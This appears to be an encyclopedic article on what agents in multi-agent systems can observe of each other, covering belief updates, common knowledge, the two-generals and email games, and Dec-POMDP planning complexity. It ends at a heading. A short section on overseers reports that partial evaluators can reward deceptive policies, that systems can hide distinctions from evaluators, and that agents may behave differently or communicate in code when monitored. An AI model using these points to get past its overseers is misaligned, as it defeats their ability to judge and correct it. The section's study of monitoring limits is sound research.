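# Observability in multi-agent systems: what an agent can know about the states and actions of others

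## What one agent can observe of another

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment and affect each other's results. *A Concise Introduction to Multiagent Systems and Distributed AI* (Vlassis, 2003) defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The definition covers people, robots, bidding programs and language-model agents (large language models that run in a loop, planning, acting through software tools and reading the results).

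Agents in a system seldom have the same information because each has its own sensors in a different location. Observability is how well an agent can infer the states, actions or information of other agents from the signals it receives. It matters because the best action for one agent usually depends on what the others are about to do. For example, two drivers who reach a crossroads together would each like to go first but would rather stop than crash, so neither can choose well without some idea of what the other will do.

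### Two robots in a warehouse

Suppose two robots, Red and Blue, fetch shelves in a warehouse with four aisles. The shelving blocks the view, so each robot can see the other only when both are in the same aisle.

The *state* of the warehouse is everything about it at a given moment that matters to the task: where the robots are, which way they face, what they carry, where the shelves stand and which of them are on order. An *action* is a single move, such as turning, driving forward or lifting a shelf. After each round of actions, the state changes and each robot receives a signal, its *observation*. The *observation function* gives the probability of each signal an agent might receive, given the state and the actions. For example, Red's camera might register a robot nine times out of ten when Blue is in Red's aisle, and register nothing when Blue is anywhere else.

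An agent's *history* is the sequence of its observations and its own actions so far, and its *policy* is the rule that turns this history into the next action. Vlassis notes that a full history can become too large to store. Acting on the latest observation alone avoids this problem, and it works if that observation reveals the whole state. In the warehouse, it doesn't reveal the whole state. If Red observed Blue leaving for aisle 3 a moment ago and the camera now shows an empty aisle, Red needs its history to know where Blue was heading.

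Red can use its history to form a *belief*, meaning probabilities over what it cannot observe. Suppose Red is in aisle 1 and has no idea where Blue is, so each aisle gets 25%. The camera registers nothing. The chance that Blue is in aisle 1 and the camera misses it is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the chance that Blue is elsewhere and the camera registers nothing is 0.75. Dividing by the total, 0.775, gives about 3% for aisle 1 and 32% for each of the others.

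When things move, the belief has to move too. For an agent on its own, the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over all the old states s, b(s) is the old belief, T is the chance that action a turns s into s′, and O is the chance of the new observation o. With two robots there is a catch: T now depends on Blue's action as well, and Red may not see it.

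Suppose a customer has ordered a shelf in aisle 3, and Red thinks there is a 50% chance that Blue knows about the order. If Blue knows, it will be in aisle 3; otherwise, it could be anywhere. Given the same blank camera reading, Red now puts the probability that Blue is in aisle 3 at 70%. The camera is no better than before, but Red's estimate of Blue's location now depends on what Red assumes about Blue's information and policy.

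*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) builds a formal model around this dependence. It uses a game to show the weakness of a simpler approach, which treats other agents as random noise in the environment. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. The player can listen for growls, at a penalty of 1, but hears them from the wrong side 15% of the time. If another agent may also be opening doors, two growls in a row from the left are weaker evidence, because the situation may have changed between them. A player who treats the other agent as noise also never learns its habits. In the paper's framework, a belief therefore covers both the physical state and a model of the other agent, consisting of that agent's history, policy and observation function. This can lead to a regress,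 because Blue's policy may rest on a model of Red, which contains a model of Blue, and so on. In general, a computer can therefore only approximate the right belief.

If Red and Blue also receive the same reward, the warehouse can be modeled as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a team whose members observe different things.

### State, actions, information and goals

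Red might want to know Blue's physical state, its actions, its information, or its policy and goals. Knowing one of these does not necessarily reveal the next, even at close range. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), for example, describes Multi-Robot Warehouse, a research simulation in which each robot by default receives data on the three-by-three block of squares around it. The smallest layout measures 10 by 11 squares, according to *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), so a robot sees 9 squares out of 110. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes the full state of the same simulation as the position and heading of every robot, the position of every shelf, and which shelves are due for delivery.

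For each visible square, the robot receives seven numbers describing the physical state: one for whether a robot is there, four for that robot's heading, one for whether a shelf is there and one for whether that shelf is on order. None of them shows whether the other robot is carrying anything. Empty robots can drive underneath shelves, so a robot in the same storage square as a shelf might be lifting it or passing below it. Vlassis uses the term perceptual aliasing for different states that produce the same observation. More accurate sensors do not remove the ambiguity, but knowing the rules sometimes does. For example, robots may not set shelves down in a corridor, so if a shelf is in a corridor, a robot must be carrying it.

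Even if Red saw Blue's state perfectly, it would still not see Blue's actions. If Blue is in the same square, facing the same way, for two consecutive steps, it may have tried to drive into an occupied square or to lift a shelf where there was none. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, point out that agents playing robot soccer or working alongside people have to infer each other's actions from changes in the environment. Their survey of methods for predicting other agents leaves this problem aside and assumes that the observer has some way to identify the actions.

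Blue's information is harder to observe. If Red knows where Blue stands and how Blue's sensors work, Red can calculate what Blue sees now, but Blue's position may not reveal what it saw ten minutes ago or heard over the radio. The gap between what one agent knows and what another can observe of it is wide among language-model agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers an agent that delegates parts of a job to sub-agents. The sub-agents have their own prompts, reasoning, and perhaps tools, and none of this automatically reaches the delegating agent. Even if the sub-agents sent everything, a delegating model whose context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is no bigger than theirs could not hold it all.

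An agent's action may fit several goals. If Blue drives north up the aisle, it could be fetching a shelf, returning one or getting out of the way. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) explains that watching for longer helps because fewer goals fit every action as the sequence grows. But the observer first needs a model of the possible goals and plans, and a rival that would lose an advantage by revealing its goal has a reason to keep its actions ambiguous. Even when the observer knows an agent's goal, much of its policy remains unknown, because the policy also covers situations that have never come up.

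### How the knowledge arrives

Red can learn about Blue by direct observation, by messages, or by inference from Blue's effects on the warehouse they share.

An agent can observe another directly without the other's help, but doing so takes computing power. *On the Monitoring Selectivity Problem* (Kaminka, 2001) describes a continuum from full knowledge of one's peers to very little. An agent with too little knowledge can't do its part, but full knowledge is often out of reach, if only because of the processing it requires. Kaminka compares this to people who lose count while monitoring someone else's counting.

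Messages can convey information that no camera picks up, such as an order Blue has received or the aisle it will visit next. Formally, a message is an action by the sender and part of the receiver's observation, so the observation function covers it, including the chance that it gets lost. *MASBench* (2026), a test of collaboration among language-model agents, for example, gives each agent a local view of the environment plus the messages that others sent it in the last round. But a message contains only what the sender put into it, and Blue may be mistaken, out of date or, if it is a rival, lying. Communication can also be interrupted. Kaminka mentions teams whose members could not communicate continuously and watched each other instead to confirm that they still agreed.

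Red can infer what Blue has done from its effects, even when Blue is silent and out of sight. Suppose Red returns to aisle 2 and finds a shelf gone. If they are the only two robots in the building, Red can conclude that Blue took it, but if there are ten, Red learns only that one of the others did. Agents can sometimes coordinate without knowing which agent did what. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested language-model agents that work out a division of labour from the scene alone, using facts such as which targets remain and which stations are free. The scene does not link these facts to particular agents, and withholding the record of the others' past actions did not significantly lower the results. So some coordination problems may not require agents to observe each other more. However, the scene in that test included the global state of the world, which is far more than Red ever observes.

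### Private and public observations

Suppose the warehouse computer radios Red that shelf 17 is on order, and separately radios the same message to Blue. Both robots now know this, but neither can tell that the other does. Each message is a *private observation*, a signal that only one agent receives. If the computer instead announces the same message over a loudspeaker that both robots know they can both hear, the announcement is a *public observation*. Only the announcement makes the order common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

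*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) splits each agent's observations into a private part and a public part that all agents share. For example, a traveller may know that a friend would gladly pick them up from the airport, and the friend may know that the traveller would like this, but if they never talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

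The example also shows why the label has to be there from the start. Whether a fact is public depends on how it arrived, so players can't tell from its content alone. Kovařík and colleagues show that this information can't be recovered from the classical game tree, which records only what each player can tell apart on that player's own turn, because two games with different public information can have the same tree. The loss matters in practice because players can use public information to rule out every situation that conflicts with it and count on the others to do the same. Poker programs have used this to break an enormous game into manageable pieces.

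### Engineers' uses of the word

The word "observability" comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán introduced it for linear systems. A system is observable in this sense if an engineer can reconstruct its internal state from its outputs. For example, an engineer can estimate the traffic inside a road tunnel by measuring how fast vehicles enter and leave. Software engineers later borrowed the term to mean how well one can understand a running system from its logs, measurements, and traces (records that link the steps of a single task).

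Both uses are relevant to Red's problem. In control theory, the question is whether the signals contain enough information for any observer to determine the hidden state. Software engineers have the more mundane worry of whether anyone arranged to record what an investigator will later need. Both questions are harder with agents, because the hidden state includes another agent's beliefs and policy, and because an agent may behave differently when something is watching it.

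### The overseer

The robots usually have an overseer, which is a person, organisation or monitoring system that watches agents and may intervene. Formally, an overseer is another observer with its own observation function, and it does not necessarily see more than the agents do. A shift supervisor might read every radio message and still be unable to see aisle 3. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) models a manager agent that sees the task plan, resource data and chat history, but may not see the workers' detailed logs, the contents of what they produce or the preferences of the people who want the work done.

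An evaluator who sees only part of what an agent does can reward the wrong policy. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Lang and colleagues, treats a human evaluator's observation as a function of the agent's full run and compares the score the evaluator gives with the score the run deserves. Suppose a supervisor wants undamaged deliveries but sees only the total number of deliveries. A careful policy that makes 90 deliveries and damages none scores 90, while a careless policy that makes 100 and damages 20 scores 100 but deserves 80. The supervisor prefers the careless policy because its score is 20 too high, which more than offsets its 10 fewer undamaged deliveries. In general, a worse policy can score highest only if the evaluator overrates it, relative to the better policy, by at least the difference in their real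 performance.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that adding a monitor lets a group of monitors tell more cases apart only if the new one separates cases that none of the existing ones can. Another delivery counter would not help the supervisor tell the two policies apart, but a damage sensor would. Mahran also shows that if a system draws finer distinctions than its evaluator, it can answer as though it did not. That proof assumes the system keeps no memory between tests, so it does not apply directly to agents with histories.

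Even complete records of several language-model agents may be hard to use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the reasoning behind a decision can be spread across many agents' contexts and handoffs, so no single log contains all of it. A model's written reasoning may not match what it then does, but it remains one of the best tools an overseer has. Monitoring can also make the records less informative if it puts pressure on agents to communicate in code.

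### Kinds of evidence

How much these limits matter in practice is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one. Theorems establish what any agent could work out from given signals in every system that meets their assumptions, but not whether a particular warehouse meets them. Laboratory games change what human players can see and keep everything else fixed, so they can link changes in cooperation to changes in observation, at least for those players and stakes. Researchers can delete a single item from the observation of a trained agent or language-model agent and measure the difference, but the result may not carry over to another model or task. Records of deployed systems show failures that happened in real work, but they omit whatever nobody logged and seldom include the comparison needed to establish the cause. Policy analyses and official reports can establish who has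 access to which records and who has the authority to act on them, though rarely whether that access prevents harm.

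## Proofs about knowledge: why unreliable messages block certain coordination

In the warehouse, a loudspeaker announcement gave Red and Blue common knowledge of an order, whereas separate radio messages left each robot unsure what the other had heard. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that some joint actions require common knowledge, and that no number of messages will produce it when messages may get lost.

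### What an agent knows

Halpern and Moses describe a system by the set of all the ways it could unfold. An agent's history at any moment usually fits many possible situations, which the agent cannot tell apart. The agent *knows* a fact if the fact holds in all of them.

When the computer radios Red and Blue separately and never radios a false order, the shelf is on order in every situation that fits Red's history, so Red knows that it is. But radio messages sometimes get lost, so Red's history also fits a situation in which Blue's copy never arrived. Red therefore does not know that Blue knows this, even if Blue's copy did arrive.

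Knowledge in this sense is stricter than belief. An agent can be 97% confident that an aisle is empty and be wrong, but it cannot know something false. Under this definition, an agent also knows everything that follows from its history, however long that would take to calculate. This makes impossibility proofs stronger, because if an agent with unlimited reasoning could not know a fact, a real one can't either.

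Groups can know things in several ways. Suppose Red knows that a customer has ordered a lamp, and Blue knows that the lamp is on shelf 17. Neither robot knows that the customer's order is on shelf 17, but anyone with both histories would. The robots have *distributed knowledge* of this fact, meaning that it holds in every situation that fits both histories. Distributed knowledge is of little use until the group's members pool what they know, which groups of language models often fail to do.

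If Red and Blue tell each other what they know, then *everyone knows* that the customer needs shelf 17. Writing E for "everyone knows" and φ for the fact, common knowledge is the endless series

Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and so on.

The whole series can be checked at once by following chains of situations. Each chain starts at the actual situation, and each step moves to a situation that at least one robot cannot tell apart from the current one. The fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation these chains can reach. A single reachable situation in which the fact is false rules out common knowledge, even if both robots are certain that this situation is not the actual one.

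An old puzzle shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob have been playing with friends, and both have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy themselves. Each time, the children answer truthfully and simultaneously.

Before the father speaks, Alice already knows that someone is muddy, because she can see mud on Bob. But she does not know that Bob knows this, because if she is clean, he sees no mud. After the father speaks, she knows that Bob knows. Both children answer "no" to the first question. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have realised that he was the muddy one and answered "yes", so she must be muddy. She answers "yes" to the second question, and Bob, by the same reasoning, does too.

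With k muddy children, all k answer "yes" to the kth question. Without the father's remark, they would answer "no" forever. Halpern and Moses add that telling each child separately, without the others noticing, would have achieved nothing.

### The two generals

The muddy children need only k levels of "everyone knows", but a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978 requires infinitely many.

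Generals A and B are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack at the same time, but either one loses if it attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A will not risk attacking. B understands this and sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B doesn't know that A has it. As Halpern (2018) points out in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but another level is always missing.

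This disposes of one way of exchanging messages. To cover every possible way, Halpern and Moses make four assumptions:

- Each general follows a fixed rule that turns its history and the time on its clock into actions, without tossing coins.
- If no message gets through, neither general attacks.
- Neither general ever attacks alone.
- Delivery is never certain. From any moment on, it is possible that no further message arrives, and a general who hears nothing cannot rule out that its own recent messages went astray.

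The proof has two steps. The first is to show that the generals can attack only if it is common knowledge that both are attacking. Suppose both are attacking. A's rule depends only on A's history, so A attacks in every situation it cannot tell apart from this one. B must also attack in all of those situations, because neither general ever attacks alone. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument so does B. Since both attack in every situation that either general considers possible, the same reasoning applies there too, so both know that both know, and so on without end.

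The other step is to show that messages cannot create this common knowledge. Suppose the generals attack after five deliveries, the last of them to B. A's history would be the same if the fifth message had been lost. Whenever a fact is common knowledge, each general knows that it is. So if the attack is common knowledge after five deliveries, it would also be common knowledge after only four. The same reasoning applies to the fourth message, then the third, and so on down to the first, so it would have to be common knowledge that both generals are attacking even when no message got through. But in that case neither attacks, and nobody can know something false. So under any rule that meets the assumptions, the generals never attack.

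The underlying theorem applies to any fact and any group of two or more agents. Over such a channel, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge at the same time without any messages. For example, if everyone can see the same perfect clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

The theorem rules out any protocol under which generals who depend on an unreliable messenger sometimes attack and are certain never to attack alone. They would need no messenger if they had agreed the day before to attack at dawn whatever happened. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) gives a reason why they might not be able to do this. In its version, only A learns whether the enemy is unprepared, and attacking a prepared enemy means defeat, so B must not attack without word from A.

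Halpern and Moses also consider a weaker requirement than simultaneous attack, that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too, perhaps days later. As long as messages may be lost, the only protocols that guarantee this are again those in which neither general attacks.

### When messages always arrive

Even when messages always arrive, a small uncertainty about timing is enough to prevent common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes a case in which Alice sends Bob a message over a channel that always delivers within, say, one second. The message does not mention when she sent it. After one second, Alice knows that Bob has it. But Bob cannot tell whether it took the full second or no time at all, so each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second. They never reach common knowledge, even if the limit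 is a nanosecond.

Common knowledge has to begin for everybody at the same instant, because nobody can know that a fact is common knowledge before the others do. Suppose Alice and Bob share a clock, and the message includes the time it was sent and is certain to arrive within one second. Then one second after that time, both know that the message must have arrived, and each knows that the other knows.

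Clocks disagree slightly, and listeners take slightly different times to understand a message. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither practical systems nor people ever gain new common knowledge. Even the father's remark about the mud would not create it, because the children might not understand him at exactly the same moment. Yet people and computers make agreements all the time. Fagin and colleagues offer two ways to resolve this paradox. One can measure time more coarsely, so that events a few milliseconds apart count as simultaneous, or accept less than perfect coordination.

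Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge that are enough for looser coordination. If a broadcast reaches all its receivers within two seconds of each other, they can have common knowledge "within two seconds", which is enough for actions that may be two seconds apart. If a broadcast is certain to reach everyone but could take any length of time, it supports only *eventual* common knowledge, which is enough for actions that everyone will take sooner or later. *Timestamped* common knowledge refers to a time on each agent's own clock, which suits systems that work in phases. Each agent may finish phase 2 at a slightly different moment, but they all know the same thing when they do.

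For many purposes, then, a loudspeaker announcement can stand in for common knowledge. Halpern and Moses suggest that agents can often act as though they had common knowledge, provided that nothing they ever observe could contradict the assumption. The remaining risk is in the interval before every agent has the information. For example, sites in a distributed database record the same transaction at slightly different times, so a program that reads two sites in between may act on inconsistent data. A single memory that all the agents read avoids this problem. If the agents' knowledge depends only on its contents, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge.

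Agents that must act simultaneously may have to wait before acting. Halpern describes a group that sends messages in rounds set by a common clock. Every message sent arrives, but one agent might crash partway through sending its messages. Suppose all the agents want to attack and none crashes. After one round, every agent has heard from every other, but they still have to wait another round because agent 1 cannot rule out that agent 2 crashed after writing to agent 1 but before writing to agent 3. If up to t agents might crash, t + 1 rounds are necessary even in a run without any crashes.

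### Accepting a small risk

Most commanders would accept a small chance of failure for a large chance of winning. Morris and Shin quantify this tradeoff. They assume that when A learns the enemy is unprepared, A writes to B, and the two then acknowledge each other's messages until one gets lost. Suppose the enemy is prepared 20% of the time and each message has a 10% chance of getting lost.

| Where the exchange stops | Probability |
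|---|---|
| No message, because the enemy is prepared | 0.2 |
| A's first message gets lost | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| B's reply gets lost | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072 |
| A's next message gets lost | 0.8 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 0.065 |
| Some later message gets lost | ≈ 0.583 |

Let a successful attack be worth 1 to the army, a failed one −2, and no attack 0. If the generals follow orders, the best plan is for A to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and for B to attack on receiving any message. They attack together 72% of the time and A attacks alone 8% of the time, for an average of 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56. If A instead waits for B's reply before attacking, B attacks alone whenever the reply gets lost, and the average falls to about 0.50. As the messenger becomes more reliable, the average under the best plan approaches that of perfect communication.

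Morris and Shin argue that a team with a shared goal can coordinate with high probability without anything close to common knowledge. This is probably the most useful answer for engineers, though it requires some idea of how often messages fail. Halpern explains that computer scientists often leave out such probabilities because messages tend to get lost in congestion, which is very hard to predict. Randomness in the protocol itself can also help. If messages can take any length of time and even one agent might crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement, but protocols that toss coins can reach it with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

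### The electronic mail game

The simple plan depends on the generals following orders. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) asked what happens when each player pursues its own interests instead. Two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are in, and they then exchange messages unreliably. Morris and Shin retell this with the generals, giving each general 1 for taking part in a successful attack, −2 for a failed one and 0 for staying in camp, whatever happens to the other.

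Suppose B hears nothing. Either the enemy is prepared (probability 0.2) or A's first message got lost (0.08). The chance that the enemy is prepared is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%, so B stays in camp.

Now suppose A knows that the enemy is unprepared and has written to B, but no reply comes. Either A's message got lost, which has a probability of 0.1, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that A's own message got lost is

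0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 1 / (2 − 0.1) ≈ 0.53.

If A's message was lost, B heard nothing and will stay in camp. Even if B were sure to attack otherwise, A's expected payoff from attacking would be 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or about −0.58. Staying in camp yields 0, so A stays.

Suppose B received A's message and replied, but has heard nothing since. By the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that the reply got lost. B can work out that A will not attack in that case, so B doesn't attack either. The same reasoning then rules out an attack by A after one reply, by B after two messages, and so on, even after a hundred messages have been delivered.

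A more reliable messenger would not help. If each message is lost with probability q, a sender that gets no reply assigns probability 1/(2 − q), which is always more than half, to its own message having been lost. If only one message in a thousand went missing, silence would be rare, but a sender who met it would still think its own message slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply.

The generals who followed orders faced the same odds, but the obedient A also counted B's losses if B attacked alone. If the obedient A stays in camp after getting no reply, there is a 47% chance that B is marching to defeat, and the army loses 0.95 on average. If A attacks, the average loss is only 0.58, so A attacks. The self-interested A ignores B's losses and stays in camp, which is enough to prevent the victory both generals want.

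The result also depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a failed attack were 0.5 instead of 2, A would do better to attack without a reply, provided that B attacks on hearing the first message, and the chain of reasoning would stop there. The result also assumes that players follow the chain to its end, and real people may well give up after a few steps. The details of the exchange seem to matter less. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) finds that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

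### How much shared belief is enough

If self-interested players cannot have common knowledge, they need an approximation to it. The email game shows that a long but finite series of "A knows that B knows" may not be close enough. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced certainty with probability. A fact is *common p-belief* if each player gives it a probability of p or more, each also gives a probability of p or more to all the players doing so, and so on without end.

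Nobody can check an endless series of beliefs about beliefs one level at a time. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) restates Monderer and Samet's shortcut. If, whenever some event happens, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to both that event and the fact in question, then the fact is common p-belief whenever the event happens.

For example, suppose A sends B a single message and B cannot reply. The relevant event is the message's arrival. When the message arrives, B is certain that it has, A gives this a probability of 0.9, and both are certain that the enemy is unprepared. It is therefore common 0.9-belief that the enemy is unprepared, which is enough for even self-interested generals to attack. If B attacks on receiving the message, A's expected payoff from attacking is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Once B receives the message, B knows that A will attack.

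So the generals can coordinate with one message, but not if they acknowledge each message and then have to wonder why a reply hasn't come. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives an example of how extra information can reduce shared belief. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening and neither player has any further information. Both believe it at 99%, both know that they do, and the event is common 0.99-belief. If the players then receive information of the kind that the email exchange produces, the event is as likely as before, but it is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

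The pattern of messages therefore matters more than their number. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that two players can coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way, instead of one player informing the other, and messages get lost rarely enough. How rarely depends on the payoffs. For example, if the mediator wrote to each general separately and each message had a 10% chance of being lost, a general who got the news would think it 90% likely that the other had it too.

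Noisy sensors can undermine shared belief even without messages. Kajii and Morris consider two observers who each read a point on a circular scale, such as a compass bearing, and whose readings always lie within a small margin of each other. If the margin is zero, any true fact about the readings is common knowledge. With even a small positive margin, this fails for some facts, such as the fact that neither reading is close to north. An observer who reads south can be certain of this fact, but one whose reading is nearer to north might not be sure that the other is sure. Each further level of belief excludes more of the scale until no readings remain, so the fact is never common p-belief for any p above one half, however small the margin.

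Morris and Shin report that in games with a finite number of players and actions, if players can coordinate when they have common knowledge of the game, they can nearly do so with common p-belief, provided that p is close enough to 1. This no longer holds when players choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose players may meet at any time of day, want above all to choose the same time, and would all gain if that time suited the weather. With common knowledge of the weather, they can always pick the best time. With common p-belief, however close p is to 1, Morris and Shin find that the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same time every day, whatever the weather.

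## Proofs about planning: what separate observations cost a team

The two generals made one decision each, so their plans were few enough to compare by hand. Red and Blue decide again at every step, and each relies on observations the other does not have. Suppose an engineer has an exact model of the warehouse and wants to write the best possible policies for both robots before they start work. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no efficient method can do this for every such team, although efficient methods exist for a single robot that sees everything.

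### The model in full

The proof concerns the Dec-POMDP, the standard team model. For two agents, it consists of:

- a finite set of states S, including a known starting state
- a finite set of actions for each agent, A₁ and A₂
- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) that the actions a₁ and a₂ turn state s into state s′
- a reward R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), which is a single number for the whole team
- a finite set of observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂
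- the observation function O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′), which gives the probability that agent 1 observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂
- the horizon T, which is the number of steps.

The engineer looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward over T steps. The engineer chooses both together, so Red's program can contain a copy of Blue's, but once the robots start work, each must act on its own history. The policies don't need to involve chance, because a team that tossed coins to choose between pairs of policies would have an expected total reward equal to the average of those pairs' rewards, which is never more than the highest of them.

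A *decentralized Markov decision process* (Dec-MDP) is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' latest observations, put together, always reveal the full state. The warehouse would be a Dec-MDP if, for example, each robot always knew its own position and load, and these were the only things that ever changed.

### Why the team has no single belief to plan from

Beliefs make planning more manageable for a robot working alone. If two histories lead to the same belief with the same number of steps left, the same action is best after both. The engineer can therefore ignore the histories and use dynamic programming, which finds the best last action for each belief, then the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

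Mahajan and Mannan (2013) explain in *Decentralized stochastic control* why it doesn't carry over directly to a team. Suppose the engineer tries to find the best actions for each value of a shared summary of the situation. Both robots must be able to work out the summary, so it can contain only what both know. But a robot that acts on this summary alone ignores what only its own sensors have detected.

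The engineer could instead let each robot plan from its own belief. Red's belief then has to cover what Blue will do, which depends on Blue's policy, so the engineer can find the best policy for Red only after fixing one for Blue. Improving the two policies in turn leads to a pair that neither robot can improve alone, but Mahajan and Mannan note that such a pair can be arbitrarily worse than the best pair. Suppose any shelf takes two robots to lift, and a light shelf is worth 1 and a heavy one 100. If both policies send the robots to the light shelf, neither robot gains by going to the heavy one alone.

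### How hard the problem is

Complexity theorists study questions with yes-or-no answers, so they ask whether any joint policy earns at least some given amount. Finding the best policy can't be easier than answering this. They then ask how the necessary time or memory grows with the length of the problem's description, which here consists mostly of tables of probabilities and rewards. Five classes of problem matter:

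- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take much longer.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.
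- **EXP** contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where a slightly longer description can double the work.
- **NEXP** is like NP, but the solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. This makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

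The results for planning over a limited number of steps come from three papers. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied single agents in 1987. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman wrote the second, a conference paper, and Bernstein, Givan and colleagues published its journal version under the same title in 2002.

| Who observes what | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| One agent observes the full state | P-complete |
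| One agent observes part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents have separate observations | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents have separate observations that together reveal the full state | NEXP-complete |

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or PSPACE, but P is known to differ from NEXP, so no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP. If EXP also differs from NEXP, as most complexity theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

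These results assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Bernstein and colleagues point out that this assumption makes the proof of difficulty stronger, since removing it can't make the general problem easier. If the agents work forever, the problem becomes undecidable under several ways of measuring long-run reward, so no algorithm can answer every case, however long it runs.

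The number of policies is only part of the difficulty, but it grows quickly even in a small example. Suppose each of two robots has three actions and two possible observations, and works for four steps. Each robot takes its first action before observing anything, its second after one observation, and so on, so it can have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories of observations. A policy picks one of the three actions for each history. Each robot therefore has 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 policies, and the number of pairs of policies is the square of that, about 206 trillion. A fifth step raises the number of pairs to about 4 × 10²⁹.

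A central computer that received both robots' observations and controlled both robots would have even more policies to choose from, about 10⁸¹, because it could react to every combination of observations. But it could decide separately what to do after each of the 47,989 possible histories of joint actions and observations. Each decision would require comparing only nine pairs of actions, for a total of about 430,000 comparisons. Red and Blue's decisions can't be separated like this, because each robot's action has to suit every history the other might have, including histories that the other knows did not occur.

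### The tiling proof

To prove that planning is this hard, Bernstein and colleagues start from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. A player has several types of square tile, with rules about which types may stand side by side, which may stand one above the other, and which type must go in the top left corner. The question is whether the player can fill a grid of a given size without breaking a rule. The puzzle has a short description even when the grid is huge. A 1,024 by 1,024 grid has more than a million squares, but its side length takes only 11 binary digits to write down.

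The proof turns each puzzle into a task for two agents. Imagine a referee who questions Red and Blue in separate rooms. The referee picks two squares at random, shows one to each robot, and asks each which tile belongs there. The team loses a point if the answers break any of these rules:

- If both robots have the same square, they must name the same tile.
- If Red has the corner square, Red must name the corner tile.
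- If Red's square is directly to the left of Blue's, the tiles must fit side by side.
- If Red's square is directly above Blue's, the tiles must fit one above the other.

If the puzzle has a solution, both robots can memorise it and never lose a point. Conversely, if the robots' policies never lose a point, whichever squares the referee picks, the rule about identical squares makes both policies describe the same tiling, and the other rules make that tiling a solution. The best expected reward is therefore zero if the puzzle has a solution and less than zero if it doesn't. An efficient way to plan for any two agents would also solve every tiling puzzle efficiently, and therefore every other problem in NEXP.

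The robots must be in separate rooms so that they can't adjust their answers to suit the pair of squares the referee asks about. Suppose only a black tile may go to the right of a white tile, and no tile may go to the right of a black one. No row of three squares can satisfy these rules, but a single robot that saw both squares could still appear to follow them by answering "white, black" for squares 1 and 2 and again for squares 2 and 3. When the referee questions the robots separately, Red has to name a tile for square 2 without knowing whether Blue has square 1 or square 3.

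The task must also have a short description, or the translation would prove nothing. The referee therefore reveals the squares one binary digit at a time, which takes 40 steps for the grid of 1,024 by 1,024. The state stores only how the squares relate to each other, such as whether their digits so far are equal. This keeps the description small even though each robot's policy has to cover more than a million squares.

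The problem is also in NEXP, because a joint policy for T steps is at most exponentially long and a computer can calculate its expected reward in exponential time.

### When the team jointly observes everything

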